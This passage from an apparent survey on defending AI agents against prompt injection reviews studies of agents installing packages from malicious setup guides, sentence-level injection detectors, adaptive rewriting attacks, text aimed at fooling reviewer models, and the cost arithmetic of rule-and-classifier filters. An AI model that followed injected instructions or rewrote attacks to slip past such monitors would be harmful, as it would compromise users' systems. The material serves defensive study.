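Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, tested more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They asked agents to set up projects whose documentation named the wrong package, an untrusted source or a version with a known security flaw. The request contained no security warning, so the agents had to notice the problem while working on the setup. They tested nine combinations of a model and a harness, the program that runs the model's commands. An attack counted as caught only if the agent avoided or flagged it before installing anything.

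| Problem in the documentation | Caught |
|---|---|
| Obvious misspelling of a package name | 268 of 270 runs |
| Plausible variant of a package name | 217 of 270 |
| Untrusted outside source | 30 of 90 |
| Version with a known flaw | 0 of 270 |

The agents did well when the error was visible in the text, such as a misspelled name, and badly when they had to check a fact outside it. An unfamiliar source is hard to judge from the text alone because it may be a company's own server. Bagmar and Saraf found the option for adding a source in more than 5,500 README files on GitHub, so a rule that flagged this option would block a great deal of legitimate software.

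Detection depended on the harness as well as the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught the untrusted outside source in all ten runs under GitHub's Copilot CLI and in none of ten under Claude Code. When the untrusted source was on the same computer, Claude Opus 4.8 caught it in all ten runs under Claude Code but in only 9 of 30 under Copilot CLI. Bagmar and Saraf attribute these differences to Copilot's security instructions and to a pause for approval in Claude Code. Their explanation is plausible, but switching harnesses changes both features at once, along with much else.

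More specific prompts helped a lot. On another attack involving an untrusted source, three OpenAI models together caught the attack in 14 of 15 runs, up from none, when the prompt told them to examine names and sources. The same prompt did not improve detection of flawed package versions. When a different prompt told Sonnet to check versions, it refused one flawed package in all ten runs, up from two. The models evidently had the information needed to identify the flaws but did not check for them unless prompted, so an operator has to anticipate each kind of problem, as a rule writer does.

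### Adding the request and the rest of the document

Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, give the detector some of the missing context. Their classifier checks each sentence of a document before the agent reads it, and deletes the sentences it flags. It receives the sentence's own embedding, together with a measure of how the sentence changes the whole:

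E(request + document) − E(request + document without the sentence),

where E is the embedding of a text. In the invoicing guide, the sentence about the archive should change the embedding in a different way than it does in the weather guide. The classifier still has no information about who controls the archive.

Liu and colleagues tested the detector on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, two collections of simulated tasks, such as banking and shopping, in which the agent retrieves documents that may contain attacks. On AgentDyn, the harder of the two, the agent completed 36.7% of 60 tasks when there was no attack. This fell to 28.3% when the detector did not receive the user's request, and to 16.7% when it received the request but not the surrounding text. Attacks that adapted to the detector were no more successful without this context, so the context seems mainly to help the detector delete fewer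 harmless sentences.

That benefit is uncertain, however. Raising the detector's threshold makes it delete fewer sentences, which should help the agent, but the share of completed tasks fell by 13 points to 23.3%. If that drop was due to chance, the 8-point loss from leaving out the request may be too. On AgentDojo, the three versions performed about equally well.

### Training on rewritten attacks

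Dalvi and colleagues designed a spam filter to account for how senders would change their messages to evade it. Training this detector on disguised attacks can similarly prepare it for evasion. Liu and colleagues compared two ways of producing such attacks.

One method changes only the 2,048 numerical features that the detector uses to represent each sentence. The training program shifts each feature of a malicious sentence by at most a quarter of the average size of such features, in the direction that makes the sentence look more harmless to the detector. It keeps the label "malicious" and trains on the result. This takes little compute and targets the detector's current weaknesses, but there may be no real sentence with those features. It is like training a spam filter on altered word counts without writing an email that contains those words.

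The other way uses real sentences. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, rewrites each malicious instruction in seven styles, with three versions per style, and the program puts every version back into its document. An attacker could actually send these rewrites, but the model gets no information about which ones the detector misses.

In both methods, a weight α sets how much the disguised attacks count:

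training loss = α × loss on disguised attacks + (1 − α) × loss on the original data.

In the adaptive test, another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rewrote each attack over six rounds, with feedback each time on whether the attack had succeeded. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini. In the table, "tasks" is the share of tasks the agent completed without an attack, and "attacks" is the share of adaptive attacks that succeeded.

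| Detector | AgentDojo: tasks | AgentDojo: attacks | AgentDyn: tasks | AgentDyn: attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 52.5% | 46.7% | 35.1% |
| Ordinary training | 57.6% | 8.0% | 36.7% | 8.6% |
| Paraphrases, α = 0.001 | 58.8% | 8.1% | 27.8% | 10.4% |
| Numerical changes, α = 0.01 | 49.4% | 4.2% | 24.7% | 6.9% |
| Paraphrases, α = 0.01 | 50.5% | 3.8% | 26.1% | 6.5% |
| Numerical changes, α = 0.05 | 44.0% | 2.1% | 7.0% | 2.9% |
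| Paraphrases, α = 0.05 | 41.7% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 1.6% |

Most of the protection came from the detector itself. With ordinary training, it reduced the success rate of fixed attacks from 59.6% to zero on AgentDojo and from 50.0% to 3.5% on AgentDyn. Adaptive attacks succeeded more often, but still less than 10% of the time. A competing detector, PIGuard, also stopped every fixed attack on AgentDojo, but 26.7% of the adaptive attacks succeeded against it.

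Training on disguised attacks at α = 0.01 roughly halved the attacks that still succeeded on AgentDojo, but lowered task completion by about 8 points. Disguised attacks have almost no weight at α = 0.001, which is the fairest baseline because its results are also averages over three training runs. At α = 0.05 on AgentDyn, the agent could complete almost no tasks, so the low attack success rate there doesn't show that the defense worked. Paraphrases did slightly better than numerical changes at α = 0.01, but the two methods performed similarly throughout, which is useful because numerical changes don't require a language model.

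Six rounds is a small budget for an attacker. The adaptive attacks were also less successful than the fixed ones without a defence, so a stronger attacker probably exists. These tests also did not include setup guides, where deleting whole sentences may work badly because one sentence can contain both a harmful instruction and a necessary installation step.

### When the text addresses the reviewer

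Attackers can use the text they write to argue for a favourable verdict from a semantic reviewer, a weakness that regular expressions lack. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) tested seven language models on 100 malicious or abusive scripts and found that text aimed at the reviewing model made some miss more of the scripts and others more suspicious.

A common defence is to mark the reviewed text as data and tell the model not to follow any instructions in it. The chatbot framework of Ahmed and colleagues labels each passage by its source, states that retrieved documents cannot override the operator, and scans those documents for known attack phrases. By itself, this layer lowered the success rate of attacks from 71.4% to 51.8%, with false alarms on 1.3% of harmless queries. Adding it to their other two layers lowered the rate from 26.7% to 11.3%. They did not test the labels and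 the scan separately, so the labels may have contributed little. Liu and colleagues tested Spotlighting, which also marks untrusted text, and found that it lowered the success rate of adaptive attacks only from 52.5% to 46.8% on AgentDojo and from 35.1% to 34.6% on AgentDyn.

Marking text as data should work better for a reviewer than for an agent. An agent has to follow most of a setup guide to install anything, whereas a reviewer never needs to follow any of it. But the tests above measured chatbots and agents, so they are only indirect evidence about reviewers.

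A fixed output format limits the damage a misled reviewer can do. If a program accepts only "safe" or "unsafe", the reviewer cannot pass the attacker's instructions to the agent in a long explanation, though it can still give the wrong verdict. Cloudflare also found that some models sometimes returned garbled text or a refusal instead of a verdict. An operator should therefore hold back anything that has not received a valid "safe".

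### Checks that do not rely on the wording

Cloudflare recommends deleting comments from code before a model reviews it and comparing any claims about safety with what the code does. Deleting comments is easy because they have no effect when the code runs. The same method doesn't work for a README, because the agent acts on the prose itself.

Running the instructions can provide more independent evidence, as it did for agent skills. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia*, test whether a task needs the permissions that a project's instructions ask for. A language model first lists those permissions. An agent then does the task in a sandbox with all of them, and again with one removed at a time, so n permissions require n + 1 runs. Aletheia flags the instructions if three conditions hold for any permission:

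- The result with all permissions passes the task's tests.
- The result without this permission passes them too.
- Removing the permission really reduced what the agent could do.

The third condition is necessary because permissions overlap. Removing access to one file changes nothing if the agent may still read the whole folder.

The invoicing program would install without access to the archive, so Aletheia would flag its guide however politely it was worded. For the weather project, a test that checked whether the readings had arrived would fail without that access, so Aletheia would not flag the guide. The method still cannot determine who controls an archive that the task needs.

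Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious instruction files and 3 of 85 harmless ones (3.5%), at an average of 44 seconds and $0.22 per file. With so few harmless files, the true false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%. All the files came with the same small task, renaming a function, which requires hardly any access to the network or private files. Larger tasks would make it harder to tell excessive permissions from useful ones. Shi and colleagues stress that an unnecessary permission does not prove malice, because a legitimate optional step would look the same.

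An operator can also limit what the agent may do, regardless of what any reviewer decides. Kao and colleagues saw this work with OpenDevin, another coding agent. OpenDevin found the private file and issued the command to send it, but its sandbox blocked outgoing connections, so the file was not sent. Bagmar and Saraf propose a narrower limit for installations, a fixed program that checks each package's name, source and version before any of its code runs. They report that it closes most of the gap their agents left. The program is rule-based, but it checks facts about the package rather than how the documentation describes it.

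Strict limits can also stop legitimate work. Liu and colleagues tested Progent, a system that controls an agent's privileges. On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks from 52.5% to 7.8%, and the agent completed 62.0% of its tasks, compared with 65.8% without Progent. On the longer tasks in AgentDyn, attacks succeeded 8.2% of the time, but the agent completed only 4 of 60 tasks, compared with 28 without Progent.

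## What reaches the semantic classifier, and what each arrangement costs

A semantic classifier can catch only what it receives. Cisco's skill scanner has a language model read every skill, SkillSieve sends on about a seventh of them, and GuardChain sends only prompts with doubtful scores. Simple arithmetic gives a good estimate of what each choice gains and loses, whichever model is used.

### Gate and parallel review

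Let r₁ and f₁ be the recall and false-positive rate of the rules, and r₂ and f₂ those of the classifier. In a gate, the system flags an item only if both stages do. If the two stages err independently,

recall = r₁ × r₂
false-positive rate = f₁ × f₂.

Since r₂ is at most 1, the gate's recall can never exceed r₁, however good the classifier is. In parallel review, one flag is enough, so an attack gets through only if both stages miss it:

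recall = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)
false-positive rate = f₁ + (1 − f₁) × f₂.

Independence means that, whether or not the rules flagged an item, the classifier is equally likely to catch it if it is an attack and equally likely to raise a false alarm if it is harmless.

Suppose a company receives 10,000 emails, 100 of them harmful. Its rules have 60% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. Its classifier has 95% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, and costs $0.04 per email. In parallel review, the company saves a little by sending the classifier only the emails that the rules haven't flagged.

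| Arrangement | Harmful emails caught | False alarms | Emails read by classifier | Fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 60 | 495 | 0 | $0 |
| Gate | 57 | 50 | 555 | $22 |
| Classifier alone | 95 | 990 | 10,000 | $400 |
| Parallel review | 98 | 1,436 | 9,445 | $378 |

Parallel review catches 41 more harmful emails than the gate, but adds 1,386 false alarms and $356 in fees. If each false alarm costs a dollar of someone's time, each additional catch costs about $42, which is little to pay for stopping ransomware but far too much for stopping an advertisement.

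The classifier alone is better value, at about $35 for each catch beyond the gate's 57. Adding the rules catches three more emails but causes 446 more false alarms, at about $141 per extra catch. A company that can afford to have the classifier read every email should therefore keep only the rules that hardly ever raise false alarms.

Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, express the gate's advantage in odds:

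odds that a flagged item is harmful = base odds × (r₁/f₁) × (r₂/f₂).

For the company, this is 1/99 × 12 × 9.5, or about 1.15, so 54% of the gate's alarms are correct, compared with 11% for the rules alone. In parallel review, only 6% are correct, which is worse than either stage alone. In Noumi and colleagues' example, automated judges decide whether an attack on an AI system succeeded. With their assumed error rates, adding a second judge raises precision from 14% to 57% but lowers recall from 90% to 76.5%, by the same formula.

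The loss can be much larger when the stages are weak. Guo and colleagues tested a setup that flagged a skill only when a good skill scanner and two older tools agreed. False alarms fell to between 1.2% and 1.6%, but recall fell to about 36%.

### After the senders have read the rules

Now suppose the senders learn the company's rules and reword their emails, so that the rules' recall falls from 60% to 5%. The gate then catches about 5 of the 100 harmful emails, while parallel review still catches about 95.

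The rules now flag 5% of the harmful emails and 5% of the harmless ones, so a flag doesn't help tell them apart. The company is in effect sending its classifier a random 5% of the mail. The number of alarms drops from about 107 to 54, and a manager who watches only that number may conclude that attacks have decreased.

The figure of 95 holds only if the classifier handles the new wording well. If its recall on the reworded emails were 70%, parallel review would catch about 72 and the gate would catch 3 or 4. Such a drop is realistic, since free rewriting lowered even the best phishing detectors' scores by about a third.

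Tests of skill scanners provide some evidence, beyond invented examples, that a gate can keep attacks from reaching the classifier. *MalSkills* (2026) tested a scanner that filters skills with rules before a language model reads them, and attributes the scanner's weak results to the rule filter. In *SkillVetBench* (2026), a language model flagged all 19 skills that carried prompt injections, while VirusTotal flagged none and ClawScan flagged three. Using either scanner as the gate would have kept at least 16 of the 19 from the model. The model also made no errors on the rest of the test, but the test included only 22 harmless skills, so the model's true false-positive rate could be as high as about 15%.

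### When both stages make the same mistakes

Real detectors rarely err independently. If both stages catch a share r₁r₂ + c of the attacks, where c measures the extra overlap, then

gate recall = r₁r₂ + c
parallel recall = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) − c.

Overlap therefore raises the gate's recall and lowers parallel review's. Before the senders adapted in the company's case, c could be at most 0.03, because the rules caught only 60 emails in total. Parallel review would still catch at least 95.

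Overlap in false alarms matters far more. If the classifier flags exactly the same harmless emails as the rules, the gate's false alarms rise from 50 to 495 and the second stage achieves nothing. Noumi and colleagues warn that two prompts to the same model amount to one detector with extra delay, and advise choosing a second stage that comes from another company or examines a different kind of evidence.

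The SkillGate tests ran the rules alone, the model alone and the gate on the same skills, so their results can be used to check the formulas. If the rules and the model were independent, the gate would have a recall of 72.4% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%, but the measured values were 76.9% and 1.1%. A harmless skill that set off the rules was therefore more likely than average to set off the model too. By the same figures, parallel review would have caught about 93.5% of the malicious skills, compared with the 98% predicted under independence. This assumes that the model would judge whole skills as it judged the excerpts it received in the gate.

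Two semantic classifiers can also miss the same attacks. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) tested two guard models separately and together. With one type of attack, 8.0% of attempts succeeded against the first guard, 8.3% against the second, and 4.3% against both. If the guards' misses had been independent, only about 0.8% would have got past both. With another type, 3.75% got past both, almost exactly the rate expected if misses were independent. The value of a second guard depends on the type of attack, which the attacker can choose. With a third type, 13.75% of single attempts got past both guards, but the success rate rose to 56% when the attacker could keep trying.

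Models from different companies also miss some of the same attacks. Sun and colleagues tested four language models on web requests that included 117 attacks. The models made 18 misses in total, on only 8 different attacks. If the misses had been independent, they would have fallen on about 17. Adding a second or third language model as a reviewer therefore helps less than the models' separate recall figures suggest.

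### Attacks that raise no doubt

In uncertainty routing, the first stage decides the clear cases itself. Let a be the share of attacks that it blocks outright and u the share that it finds doubtful. Then

recall = a + u × r₂.

The remaining attacks, a share of 1 − a − u, never reach the second stage. Suppose a first stage blocks 50 of the company's 100 harmful emails, marks 30 as doubtful and passes 20. With the company's classifier as the second stage, the system catches 78 or 79. If the senders then find wordings that leave only 5 blocked and 10 doubtful, with 85 passed, the system catches 14 or 15. A perfect classifier would then catch only half an email more on average.

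Checking the first stage's calibration may not reveal this. Suppose it gives 9,400 harmless emails and 60 harmful ones a score of 0.02, meaning a 2% chance of harm. Only 0.6% of these emails are harmful, so the scores seem to overstate the risk slightly, even though 60% of the attacks have passed. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) raises this problem for prompt-injection detectors. Harmless inputs dominate a calibration error averaged over all inputs, so the paper proposes measuring how confident a detector is on the attacks it misses. To do this, an operator needs labeled examples of new attacks, which are scarce.

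Routing can work well on attacks that the first stage scores as at least slightly suspicious. In *CT0*, the first stage alone caught 264 of 300 harmful requests and wrongly flagged 13 of 210 harmless ones. Sending doubtful requests to the slower judge gave 94.4% recall on the full test set, but with a 14.8% false-positive rate. If 1% of the requests were harmful, precision would be about 6%.

In *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) usefully count each stage's errors as a share of all items, including those the stage did not decide. A stage that decides 10 questions out of 100 and gets two wrong has an error rate of 20% on those 10, but adds only 2 percentage points to the overall error rate.

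The same accounting reveals a bad first stage. After the senders adapt, 99% of the 9,500 emails that the company's rules pass are harmless, but the other 1% contains 95 of the 100 attacks. The method also sets a statistical limit on total errors, but only if future items resemble the labeled ones used for calibration, and an adaptive attacker works to make them different.

### Reading a random sample of what passed

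A company that cannot afford to have everything read can still send the classifier a random sample of the emails that the rules passed. If a share q of the passed emails uses a new evasion, and the classifier recognises it with probability r₂, the chance of at least one find in n reviews is

1 − (1 − q × r₂)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance, n has to be about 3/(q × r₂). The next table uses the company's classifier.

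| Share of passed emails using the evasion | Reviews needed | Fees | False alarms along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 314 | $13 | 31 |
| 0.1% | 3,152 | $126 | 315 |
| 0.01% | 31,533 | $1,261 | 3,153 |

Finding evasions this way takes little effort when attackers use them on a large scale, but not when they are rare. False alarms take up more of the effort, because a person has to read the alarms to find the three or so that are real.

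After the senders adapt, reviewing a random 5% of the passed emails would take 475 reviews and cost $19. The classifier would probably find four or five harmful emails and raise 47 false alarms. It would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one harmful email. Reviewing this sample would nearly double the gate's fees but still cost far less than the $380 for parallel review.

The sample itself stops hardly any of the 95 attacks. It serves as a warning, and somebody has to respond by writing new rules or by sending all mail to the classifier for a while. Finding one harmful email in the sample doesn't prove that there is a new evasion, since the rules were missing 40 harmful emails before the senders adapted. A person has to read the email and notice that its wording is new. That email may then lead to many others, because attackers often work in campaigns, as they did with agent skills.

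The sample also won't reveal evasions that get past both the rules and the classifier. To find those, people have to read some passed emails without any screening, about 300 for an evasion that appears in 1% of them.

### The cases side by side

The rows below come from different tests, so they show what each arrangement changed within its own case and do not rank the systems.

| Case | Arrangement | Attacks caught | False alarms | Cost | Adaptive attacker? |
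|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam and phishing | Detectors tested separately | No consistent gain over rules | Varied by detector | One reading per email | Only against word filters |
| Web requests, Sun and colleagues | Detectors tested separately | Rules 97%, models 95% to 98% | Rules 20%, models 28% to 40% | One reading per request | Only against rules, in other tests |
| Agent skills, Sentry's scanner | Model reads everything | From 29% to 98% | From 14% to 23% | One reading per skill | No |
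| Agent skills, SkillsMetric | Proposed gate | At most 62% | About 5% before review | A fiftieth of full review, by estimate | No |
| Agent skills, SkillSieve | Gate | From 100% to 95% | From 32% to 1.5% | $0.006 a skill, against $0.01 for one model reading all | No |
| Jailbreaks, GuardChain on unseen sources | Uncertainty routing | From 28% to 40% | From 3% to 7% | About 60% of full review | No |
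| Dangerous requests, Anthropic | Gate behind a trained probe | One serious failure found in 198,000 attempts | 0.05% of traffic refused | About 1% more computation | Yes, without a copy of the classifier |
| Cyberattack requests, Google | Uncertainty routing after a probe | Overall error slightly below the language model's | Counted in the overall error | About a fiftieth of the language model's | Machine-written jailbreaks |
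| Documents read by agents | Classifier reads every sentence | Successful attacks cut from 53% to 8% | Tasks completed fell from 66% to 58% | One check per sentence | Yes, six rounds |

How much a semantic classifier can add depends first on how much the rules miss. Web attacks have to obey a formal grammar, so the rules missed few of them and the language models could add little. The rules missed far more in agent skills and phishing, where attackers could use natural language, although many trained phishing detectors failed too.

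In contrast, the firewall study *Enhanced Web Payload Classification Using WAMM* (Osama, Elebiary and colleagues, 2025) reports that its trained models blocked 96% to 100% of attacks in a test set of modified requests, an improvement of up to 86% over the Core Rule Set. The near-tie between rules and models on 117 public attacks therefore probably makes the rules look better than they are. However, the study's models classify requests by statistical and textual features, which is closer to Cloudflare's learned score than to a semantic classifier that works out what a request is for. Their success also fits Floris and colleagues' finding that better weights recover much of what the default rules lose.

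Whether the extra catches are worth the extra false alarms depends largely on the base rate. When 1% of the company's mail is harmful, switching from the gate to parallel review causes about 34 additional false alarms for each additional catch. At 10% it would cause about 3, and at 0.1% about 340. The base rate in skill registries is near 0.1%, which explains why a gate is tempting there even though the rules miss so much.

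A wrong block also does more harm in some places than in others. A registry can hold a suspicious skill for a day while a person reviews it, and the publisher loses little. A chatbot that cuts off a chemist's answer fails the chemist immediately, so Anthropic needed a false-positive rate far below any in the skill scanners' tests. An agent can fail an entire task because a classifier deleted one necessary sentence.

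Operators can reduce this problem by responding more mildly to doubtful cases. In *A Fraud-Detection-Inspired Framework for LLM Agents Security*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe a system that allows, restricts or blocks an agent's next action depending on whether the risk score is low, medium or high. Restricting can mean switching off powerful tools or asking the user to confirm. The scores draw on the whole session, so the system can detect when an agent reads a private file and, a few steps later, prepares an email to a stranger. A classifier that judged each step separately could pass both, because neither may look harmful by itself. Yu and colleagues tested the system only on simulated sessions built from templates.

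### Costs that the studies usually omit

Most of the studies report only what the computation costs, but delay can rule out an arrangement before price does. SkillSieve's four questions typically take 2 to 5 seconds, according to Hou and Yang, which hardly matters when somebody installs a skill. A firewall that held every request for seconds would drive customers away; Cloudflare's learned score takes about 275 microseconds. Cloudflare could have a language model read requests after letting them through, but that would only detect attacks, not prevent them. The small model that Yu and colleagues built ran more than nine times as fast as detectors based on language models.

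In a gate, only flagged items wait for review. If a review takes 3 seconds, the company's average email waits less than 0.2 seconds, but a security engineer whose ordinary mail quotes attacks will wait the full 3 seconds nearly every time.

The gate is also better for privacy. Parallel review sends the classifier 94% of the company's mail, while the gate sends under 6%. If another company runs the classifier, its staff or systems may handle salaries, medical notes and legal advice that no rule had flagged. SkillSieve calls models from four developers over the internet in its later stages, which is harmless for skills that are already public but might not be for a firm's private ones. An operator can keep the text in-house by using a small local model, though it would probably be less accurate. Random review also reduces privacy, because a person may read mail that nobody had reason to suspect.

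Appeals also cost money. Suppose one in ten senders complains when the company blocks a harmless email, and each complaint takes an employee ten minutes at $30 an hour. Parallel review would lead to about 144 complaints and $720 of work, nearly twice what the classifier costs. The gate would lead to five complaints and about $25 of work. Senders who don't know their email was blocked can't complain, so a low number of appeals is poor evidence of a low false-positive rate.

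Some items never get a verdict, because the model refuses, the connection fails or the program cannot read the file. Noumi and colleagues found that tools for testing AI systems often record such cases as failed attacks, which makes a system look safer than it is. A live filter that treated them the same way would let attacks through. If the company's classifier gave no verdict on a fifth of the harmful emails and the filter passed them, recall would fall from 95% to 76%. Such errors can be more common than attacks. SkillSieve's first stage reported errors on 1,623 of 49,592 skills, or 3.3%, more than three times the share of skills that Zhao and colleagues confirmed as malicious on the same marketplace.

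Finally, a language model's verdicts can change even when the policy stays the same. When Sun and colleagues gave the same payload to the same model twice, it named the same type of attack at least 98% of the time but gave the same severity rating only 71% to 82% of the time. An operator who blocked by severity would sometimes block a request and later pass an identical one. Changing the model can have a much larger effect. Skill-vetter, for example, raised about five times as many false alarms with GPT-5.4 as with Qwen3.6. The operator therefore has to keep a labeled test set, rerun it before every change of model and reset the thresholds, which means paying people to label new examples for as long as the filter is in use.
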